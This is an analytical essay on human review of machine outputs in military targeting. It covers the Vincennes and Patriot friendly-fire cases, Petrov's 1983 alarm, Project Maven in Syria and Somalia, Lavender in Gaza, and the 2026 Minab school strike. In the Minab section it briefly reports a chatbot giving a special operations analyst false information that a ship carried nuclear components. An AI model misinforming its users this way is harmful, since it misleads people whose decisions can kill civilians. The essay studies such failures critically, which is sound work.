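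In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He thought the satellite system was new and not yet reliable. Colleagues who examined the satellite images could not see a missile, and ground radar detected nothing. The radar was the best independent evidence, but it could detect missiles only several minutes after launch, and by then he had apparently made up his mind. His expectation about the size of an attack also did not depend on the satellite system, but it was an assumption about American strategy and could have been wrong.

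Most of this account rests on Petrov's own memory of a secret event that became public only in the 1990s. He spoke of a gut feeling and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even, so he was much less certain than he is in the legend. Scharre's claim that the world "almost ended" that night is hard to establish, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch would have required confirmation from several systems, though Russia had an obvious interest in saying so.

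By Petrov's account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in his log. He believed that rewarding him would have meant blaming the influential people who had built the system. Foreign organisations later gave him awards, including the Dresden Peace Prize in 2013.

Petrov doubted his screen because five missiles did not fit his idea of a nuclear attack. If the Navy's medical specialists were right, the coordinator on the Vincennes also let his expectations override the display, misreading it because a climbing airliner did not fit his idea of an F-14. Advice to trust one's own judgement over the display would therefore have helped Petrov but done harm on the Vincennes. Petrov's judgement would also be tested within minutes, when radar should have picked up any missiles, whereas Rogers believed that if he waited for proof, his ship might be attacked first.

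The table sets out what each side depended on in the four cases.

| Incident | What people needed from the machine | What the machine needed from people | What failed | What happened to those involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Altitude, course and IFF code | An operator to set the IFF query, and officers to judge what the aircraft was | The IFF setting stayed on the airport, and the crew misreported a correct altitude | No discipline; a medal for the captain |
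| Tornado, 2003 | A correct label, or a sign that the label was doubtful | Criteria suited to Iraq, IFF codes and a check against the wider air picture | Broad criteria produced a wrong label, and the crew had no good way to check it | No discipline |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A real track, and a clear display of what "ready" would do | Orders that suited the mode it was in | Interference created a false track, and the director's order released a missile | A board recommended a reprimand |
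| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Early and accurate warning | A judgement on whether the warning made sense | The satellites misread sunlight, and the human check worked | Praise, then a reprimand over the log, by Petrov's account |

### Patriot and Aegis compared

The Army and the Navy gave the final decision to fire to different people. On the Vincennes, Rogers turned the firing key himself. His adviser had wanted to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers held fire because it was giving off no radar signals. He also consulted the regional task force commander, who agreed but had no data link to check the facts. A Patriot battery could fire on its own authority in self-defence, and in automatic mode its crew could only veto a launch.

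After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that Patriot did not fire again in the campaign and that no more ballistic missiles came. Clark and McLemore therefore give too much credit to the switch to manual firing when they say it ended the friendly-fire incidents. Nobody found out whether crews under the new rules could have told friend from enemy, or received permission in time to stop a real missile.

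Training also differed. The Vincennes had the highest readiness rating, and its crew had rehearsed air attacks, small-boat attacks and the rules of engagement. But the ship left in a hurry and missed two exercises designed for the Middle East. Fogarty wanted future exercises to include targets that flew like airliners. Patriot crews spent much of their time on what the Army's board called rote drills, and the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

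Patriot crews had therefore learned to trust the computer, while the Vincennes crew had learned to trust one another. Crowe defended this trust among the crew, arguing that no one can double-check every piece of data in a battle. He was right, but the adviser needed to check only one number, and Crowe agreed that someone in that position should confirm such reports in future.

The advantage of the Navy's arrangement is that one senior officer makes the decision and can answer for it, but he may still misidentify the target. On 21 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One crew ejected just before the missile reached them, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's investigation. The data link between ships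 and aircraft had been down for three hours that evening, and the IFF had been faulty for weeks. The watch team wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed.

The cruiser and its carrier had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that the group never had time to try something, see it fail and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command also blamed a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. Although nobody died, the Navy removed the captain, Justin Hodges, from command the next month, a harsher outcome than Rogers faced.

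Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees how to question the system's labels, though Hawley thinks the training is still too short. Four accidents over 36 years are too few to show which service has the better record, especially since their systems differ in their tasks, their surroundings and how often they meet friendly aircraft.

### The challenges nobody investigated

Most of these cases are known because they ended badly; Petrov's ended well but became famous. An operator who corrects a wrong label seldom prompts an inquiry. Suppose that crews catch 95 of every 100 false alarms and shoot at the other five. Investigators would report only on the five, and someone who read only their reports would conclude that people never question the machine. The reports would be the same if there had been only five false alarms and crews had shot at all of them.

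Fogarty's report includes rare data on routine encounters. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in and around the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. None was shot down. The data do not include how often a sailor had first corrected a wrong identification, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of such errors that were caught. The challenges could also be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight nearly collided with another airliner after turning as the USS Halyburton had instructed.

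Patriot's operational tests would be a better source, because testers can count the false alarms that crews reject as well as those they act on. Hawley doesn't give these counts and reports only that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in the tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

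## AI targeting in Syria, Somalia and Gaza

The US military has used AI to find targets since late 2017, but outsiders know less about how people check the results than they learned from Fogarty's report about the Vincennes shootdown. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, unnamed officers and groups that record deaths.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. In NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), Barakat Barakat, a farm labourer, recalled that two friends were driving him home through the nearby village of Barisha when the helicopters arrived. Helicopter fire killed both friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's hand.

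Software's part in the strike became public only in 2026, when the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson described it in a book about Project Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's account. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that people had missed, which Shabibi takes to be the van, and the ground commander called in the attack.

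Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which overstates the software's role. The software correctly detected a van, and people then decided that it was hostile. But the detection may have made their judgement harder. Analysts who have watched a vehicle all evening know where it set out and who got in, but they don't know this about a vehicle that software has just detected.

They also had very little time. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes a confidential military report from 2020. Troops saw the van at 11:26 pm and watched it drive 165 metres towards them without trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit the van. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour the driver had only two or three seconds to react. At that speed the van would have covered the 165 metres in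 about 25 seconds.

US Central Command concluded that the men were enemy combatants, though nobody interviewed Barakat. Its spokesman said that the men had accelerated after the warning shots, then run towards the compound without raising their hands. He acknowledged that they had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence of weapons. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which would suggest explosives on board, but the military could not later establish what they were. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone had written it.

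Dana Pittard, a retired general, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves, but also thought it natural for a driver to keep going when he sees a shot fired in the dark. The published evidence favours Barakat's account. Receipts show he had been taking olives to a press in the days before, and the case against him is based almost entirely on how three men behaved under fire.

Central Command opened a second review and said the review was "nearing the end", according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi reports that the military never released the results. Barakat's lawyers and the reporters had worked on the case for years without knowing that software was involved, so they could not ask what it had shown the commander.

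### How accurate Maven was

Maven's early models often misidentified much simpler things. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson recalled that they mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. By 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time, according to Air Force Times, which cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year. Airwars adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder the system.

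Those figures describe models that are at least two years old, and they are hard to interpret. "60 percent" could mean that Maven found 60 percent of the objects or that 60 percent of its labels were right. These measures can differ widely, because a program that labeled every object a tank would find every tank, but most of its labels would be wrong. If 60 percent of Maven's labels were right, the earlier formula requires a human reviewer to be more than 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one, which is a low standard.

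Confidence scores could mislead analysts about how far to trust a targeting program. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. An analyst who believed the score would have trusted the program far too much, through no fault of their own.

Software can also help people avoid killing civilians. Manson told Texas Public Radio about a farmer who walked across a field that US forces were about to strike. The AI spotted him very quickly, while people took about 40 seconds to notice him, though they still called off the strike in time. A delay of 40 seconds could easily be fatal in such a case, but it is unclear from her account whether the software was running during the operation.

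### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after, which The Intercept headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The counts below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

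| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

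The table makes the higher rate look more certain than it is. One in seven is about nine of 64 strikes, and one in five is about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed and the strikes were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance.

Official figures cannot replace Airwars' counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed by an air strike in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The Pentagon's inquiry into the 2018 strike, published by The Intercept (2023), found that the people who carried it out had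 followed standard procedures. The strike came four months after Maven's arrival, but no public evidence connects the two. Airwars' counts are also limited, because better reporting from Somalia over time would look like an increase in deaths.

Several other changes came at about the same time as Maven. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike.

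The rules also changed during Airwars' "before" period, so that period mixes strikes under the strict rules with strikes under the loose ones. Comparing three periods would be more informative: before the rules changed, between that change and Maven's arrival, and after Maven arrived. If deaths per strike had already risen in the middle period, Maven could not have caused that rise. A comparison with a country where the rules loosened but Maven was absent would also help.

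Maven probably did little in Somalia at first. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it marked everything in view. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor then worked alongside them and gradually persuaded them to try again. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong, and Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky" for years.

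The software arrived in December 2017, possibly months before it affected any strike. An analysis based on the date when operators began to rely on it might give a different result, but neither that date nor the number of strikes involving Maven is public.

The Intercept acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm from what the Pentagon discloses. Airwars is correct in its more modest claim that it found no evidence of AI reducing harm. But there were so few strikes, and so many other things changed, that a moderate reduction could have gone undetected as easily as a moderate increase. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures.

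### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The software described in reports from Gaza was much closer to the decision to kill. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. An earlier system, the Gospel, marks buildings. The widely repeated figures of 20 seconds per check and a 10 percent error rate are for Lavender, not the Gospel.

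Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Fortune (2024) reported that the system at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Intelligence officers knew it was right only about 90 percent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that some people listed by mistake had a loose connection to a militant group and others had none.

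Some of those mistakes probably came from the indicators, one of which was reportedly frequent changes of phone number. Holland Michel pointed out in Just Security that civilians in Gaza often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the fighting. An indicator that worked before the war could therefore have become much less reliable once the bombing started. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

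The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one officer, whom +972 calls B. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. He handled dozens of targets a day and felt that he had "zero added value as a human". Collateral damage still had to be examined before a strike. Longreads (2024) reports the 20 seconds as one source's description of his own habit, whereas Truthdig reports it as what personnel typically did. Fortune's wording, that officers spent "seconds" on each target, is safer.

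B.'s account suggests that lack of time was not the main problem. Checking even 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, but he describes the short check as permitted and convenient, and says it saved a lot of time. According to Fortune's account, officers also considered most people on the list unimportant. Five minutes per target would have achieved little if B. had spent them listening for a man's voice.

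The voice check almost never rejects a real militant, so f in the earlier formula is close to zero, but it catches only errors that involve women. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of those belong to women. The check removes those 20 and leaves 80 wrongly marked men, such as civil defence workers or militants' neighbours. This is better than no review, but it would be hard to defend as verification.

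IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* notes that the Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. The military describes its systems as aids for analysts, who must verify that each target is legitimate. Officers could skip this check despite the rule, but +972's sources said the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to examine the intelligence behind them. Either one account of the requirements is wrong, or the two describe different periods or units.

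+972 relied on six unnamed intelligence sources. The Guardian's report used the same six, according to The Conversation, so it does not independently confirm the story. Fortune could not verify their accounts. The sources have some credibility because they described unflattering conduct of their own. Six people can show that such checks happened, but not how common they were across an army.

### How long reviewers had, and how often they said no

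| Case | Time to review an output | Outputs rejected | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barisha, 2019 | Under two minutes from sighting to strike | Not in this case | A redacted military report, and Manson's book for Maven's part |
| Somalia, from December 2017 | Not public | Operators disconnected the whole system at first; no later rate | Manson's book |
| US support for Ukraine, 2022 | Not public | Not public | Manson's book |
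| Gaza, from 2023 | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Not public | Six unnamed sources |

The operators in Somalia decisively rejected Maven, while B. came to accept almost everything that Lavender produced. One likely reason is that the operators were watching the same video as the software, so they could see when it had drawn a box around a rock. Lavender gave B. a name, and he could not tell from a man's voice whether the man was a militant. Pressure from superiors may also have differed, since Maven was a trial that the operators could abandon.

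The Ukrainian case shows that you can learn little about how staff review targets by counting them. Kraus reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its busiest day. That is about one every five minutes over 24 hours, but nobody has said how many others the staff examined and rejected. An officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been careless, or the targets may have been obvious, such as a column of tanks.

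Rejection rates are unknown mainly because of secrecy. The Pentagon classifies the number of strikes Maven has aided, and Maven has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for years. Outsiders can count strikes using wreckage, witnesses and sometimes press releases, but they cannot count rejected nominations.

The armed forces could probably calculate a rate. People in the military told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data so that an investigator can trace a decision afterwards. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she argued that the public needs to know when the military has decided not to rely on AI and how short its decision times have become. The military has sound reasons to withhold some of this, since an enemy who learned that analysts reject most detections in snow, for example, would know where to hide, but that is a poor reason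 to withhold a yearly total for a campaign that ended long ago.

A rejection rate would still not show on its own how well reviewers catch errors. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors and never rejects a correct output will reject 50. A reviewer who rejects every twentieth output without looking will also reject 50, but only about five of those will be wrong. To tell these two reviewers apart, an armed force has to find out which outputs were wrong by investigating strikes afterwards and checking a sample of the rejected targets.

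The Pentagon has become less able to track civilian harm. In May 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) found that Pentagon bodies had stopped funding the civilian-harm data platform and had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on it. DeCamp (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Anyone repeating Airwars' comparison for the current campaign in Somalia will have even less official information to work with.

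## The Minab school strike of February 2026

The public record is much fuller for one strike involving Maven. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. US databases still listed the building as a military site, and Maven had recommended it as a target.

The news agency AP reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 am, and the school's staff called parents to ask them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him their father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

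Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. AP could not confirm how many weapons struck the school itself, but satellite images show damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

There is no agreed death toll. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put it at 175 or more, and several other American outlets used similar figures. Iranian state media settled on 168. Airwars then spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under and 26 members of staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest recent figure, 156 dead including 120 children. The United Nations figure of at least 178 includes 22 people killed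 in a separate strike on a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. Airwars' count deserves the most weight because it is based on names. It also suggests that the Iranian government, which used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, did not greatly inflate the number.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. By 2017, it apparently had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

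One American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Torpey credits the same discovery to Bloomberg, and the two accounts probably go back to one piece of reporting. AP separately cites a US official who supports the account and adds that the analyst had identified the building as a school. That detail matters because a colleague could more easily overlook a note about a new wall than one that used the word "school".

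The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticised long-standing faults in 2020. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Old entries were already a known problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

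People reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times reported that they used seven-year-old imagery. That only partly explains the error, because the playground was already there by about 2019, when such an image would have been taken. The image may have been older or of poorer quality than reported. Or reviewers may have looked at a school and seen a naval facility because they expected one from the file. The Navy's medical specialists thought expectation had similarly led a sailor on the Vincennes to misread a correct altitude.

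Two more checks could have caught the mistake shortly before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on what former military leaders told the news site Semafor. The compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built up over decades and that military lawyers examined. Reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seemed odd, they would have requested a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images, pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether they did. Under this procedure, the software searches for changes only after a person has noticed something wrong, and a reviewer looking at an old image would have little reason to suspect a change.

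The other check, target vetting by the intelligence agencies, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command requested vetting. It could well have worked here, as it did for the recreation area in the sample file for "Country X".

The no-strike list of protected sites did not prevent the strike either. Wes Bryant, who began working at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

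### The dispute over Maven's part

In the first days after the strike, many people blamed a chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven at the time. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was also in the news. Defense One cautioned that Claude was only one component of a much larger system. Albergotti describes language models as quickly scanning and summarising documents for Maven's users, though The Decoder, citing earlier press reports, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the false statement that the Minab building was a military site came from an old database entry. Torpey mentions a different case in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran.

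By mid-March, two press accounts suggested that human error was responsible. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, The New York Times reported that the military's inquiry would probably attribute the strike to outdated targeting data. Semafor's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti added that AI probably would not have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

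That may be true of software built to make such a search. But the software Central Command used took in the Minab entry and recommended the site. Semafor's sources were also mostly explaining how the military normally chooses targets, so they often used "would have" and "likely" when describing this one. The Pentagon had not ruled Maven out, and Democracy Now! reported in March that the Pentagon was investigating whether the system had played a role.

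In September Bloomberg published an account with a different emphasis, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Torpey's summary, the officials described a series of preventable failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery, and overreliance on Maven by some personnel at Central Command. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for day one. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

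Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven.

The accounts from March and September are compatible, since the first explains why the database was wrong and the second why some of its users did not look for the mistake. The later account has better-placed sources, but they are anonymous, the review is secret, and nobody has said how many staff held this belief about Maven or whether any of them handled the Minab file. The sources also have interests, because an officer who blames overreliance on a product draws attention away from commanders, while a supplier prefers to talk about the customer's data. The two groups overlap, as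 several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa.

### A check that belonged to nobody

Several people or bodies could have discovered the school. The table shows how the error got past each of them.

| Who | What they could have checked | How the error got past them |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | Satellite images of the site | The analyst saw the changes, but the note stayed in an unlinked tool |
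| Later reviewers | The database entry against newer images | They reviewed the building and left the entry as it was |
| The intelligence agencies | The intelligence behind the target | They vet on request, and it is unclear whether anyone asked |
| Central Command staff | The site on a public map or a recent image | Some expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records |
| Palantir | Whether records in Maven were old or inconsistent | The company says this was not its responsibility |
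| Civilian-harm staff | The site and the no-strike list | None of them reviewed the site before the strike |

The evidence clearly shows only two parties assuming that someone else was checking. Central Command users left the task to Maven, and the company says the task was the government's. The analyst may have assumed that the note would reach the target database, or may have known that it wouldn't and had no way to send it there. The later reviewers may have checked and missed the school.

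For that one pair, the stark mismatch is a failure of interdependence in the sense used earlier, because each side depended on work that the other did not know it was supposed to do. If the Semafor account of normal procedure is right, the dependence was also circular. Reviewers would use computer vision when they noticed an anomaly, while some of their colleagues were waiting for Maven to flag anomalies, so a file with no visible problem would pass both.

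A contract that gives "the government" responsibility for data does not prevent this. The government here included both the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database, and Central Command, which used it. When reporters asked the agency about the flaws, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of the assigned analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, holds the command responsible and told the Los Angeles Times that it has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He is right that the commander's duty does not depend on what a supplier promises. But someone under that commander still has to look at the photograph, and Shanahan also called targeting a moribund career field for which he could barely find people in 2017.

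### Bad data, staff cuts or automation bias

The evidence for bad data is the strongest. Reporters learned of the 2019 note from more than one source, and the satellite images are public. Military experts told Semafor that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list, so getting the note into the target database would probably have been enough to save the school, whatever anyone believed about Maven.

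According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. If checking a target against a recent image and a public map took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. Ten people could do that in about two working days, but one person would need more than four weeks.

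Still, it is uncertain that a full team would have found the school. The building had been recognisable as a school since about 2018, but Congress did not direct the Pentagon to create the civilian protection centre until late 2022. The error then went uncorrected for two years or more while the centre existed. One former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. A more cautious claim is that the cuts removed people who had started work on a fix and might have finished it.

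Automation bias is the hardest of the three to establish. The officials described people taking the lack of a warning from a machine to mean that nothing was wrong, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator had done. But Skitka could compare those students with others who had no aid, and there is no such comparison for Minab. Reviewers had already missed the school several times in the years before the war, quite possibly without using Maven. To blame automation bias for the deaths, one would have to show that somebody would have looked at a newer image if Maven had not been there.

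Users may skip a check because they are in a hurry or because they believe the software has already done it. The mistaken belief is easier to correct. An on-screen notice such as "Maven does not check the age of this record" might have prompted some users to check, but others, with a thousand targets to prepare, might have read it and carried on.

Pentagon investigators should be able to tell from Maven's data tags whether anyone opened an image of the Minab site, and for how long. They could also run a substitution test by giving the case to two groups of other targeting staff, one with Maven's recommendation and one without. If both groups miss the school equally often, the software's recommendation made little difference.

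The pace of the campaign made all of this worse, but it is less of an excuse than it seems. Bloomberg's sources said that striking more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time for extra confirmations. But the compound had been on file for years, unlike a missile launcher that had just left its shelter, and a reviewer could have checked it at any time between 2018 and the start of the campaign. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. At Minab the assumption predated the software, and Maven helped turn it into a strike plan within minutes.

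All three failures probably contributed. It is well established that bad data put the school on the target list. Staff cuts and misplaced reliance on Maven may have made it less likely that anyone would take it off, but this is not well established.

### Palantir's new checks

After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, a check similar to the one some Central Command staff thought they had in February. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features look for reasons to drop a target and for errors that human reviewers missed. They have reportedly caught some anomalies.

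Adding the check shows that it was technically feasible within months. It does not prove that the old version was defective, since companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause. But the addition is hard to reconcile with the statement that Palantir is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. If the company sells a feature that identifies them, users will reasonably rely on it, and somebody needs to be responsible when it misses one.

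Whether the new features would have prevented the strike on the school depends on what data they can access. If every record in Maven had listed the site as a military facility, the software would have needed the analyst's note, a newer image or a public map to detect an inconsistency. Some targeting experts favour automatically comparing target records with services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review.

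The earlier arithmetic shows why a narrow check of this kind is attractive. Suppose the school is the one wrong target in a list of 1,000. A human reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound targets would reject about 50 sound targets for an even chance of saving the school. That is worthwhile only if hitting the school is at least about 100 times as bad as losing a sound target. Many people would accept that trade-off, but a commander under orders to deliver an overwhelming first strike might not. Now suppose a map search finds the school nine times in ten and wrongly flags two sound targets in 1,000. Even if staff dropped every flagged target without looking, the search would be worthwhile if hitting the school was a little over twice as bad as losing a sound target. If they spent ten minutes checking each flagged target instead, they might lose no sound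 ones. These rates are invented, and an enemy who knew about the search could add false schools to the map, which is a good reason to let a person decide.

The features could also do harm. The belief that Maven would flag stale data was wrong in February but is now partly right, and more people will hold it. An analyst who sees no warning may feel safer than before, but the absence of a warning means little unless testers have measured how many errors the features miss. Neither that figure nor the number of anomalies that turned out to be real mistakes is public.

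TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that Palantir has made civilian protection part of its sales message. Lewis sees a lack of demand as the real obstacle. He told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

### Who has answered so far

Outside organizations reached conclusions before the Pentagon published any. In March, Human Rights Watch called the attack unlawful in *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026). It said the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions and urged it to investigate the attack as a war crime.

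In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts whose findings are not binding, found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

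The mission found that the US aimed at the school building and acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness", meaning that it knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and went ahead. Some coverage makes this sound like a finding that Americans knowingly bombed a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), for example, opens by saying that the US intentionally targeted a school building, and quotes the mission's more limited wording further down.

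It is much harder to say who knew of that risk. The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed but had no known part in the strike. The people who prepared the strike may have known that their databases were often out of date without having specific doubts about Minab. The mission attributes awareness to the United States as a whole, which fits state responsibility. A prosecutor, however, would need to show that a particular person knew of the risk, and the relevant knowledge was divided among different people.

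The evidence behind the finding also has limits. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that its report drew on 73 witness interviews, satellite images, video, expert advice and 75 documents from the Iranian government. That material also had to cover Iran's killing of protesters. The mission could not enter Iran, and Hossain said further investigation was needed. The mission's case on the location and aim of the strike looks strong, but its case on what Americans knew would be much easier to judge with the Pentagon's records.

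The White House and the State Department dismissed the report. President Trump had blamed Iran in March, and in the summer he said he had not read the Pentagon's findings and did not think the US was responsible. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that American forces had hit the school.

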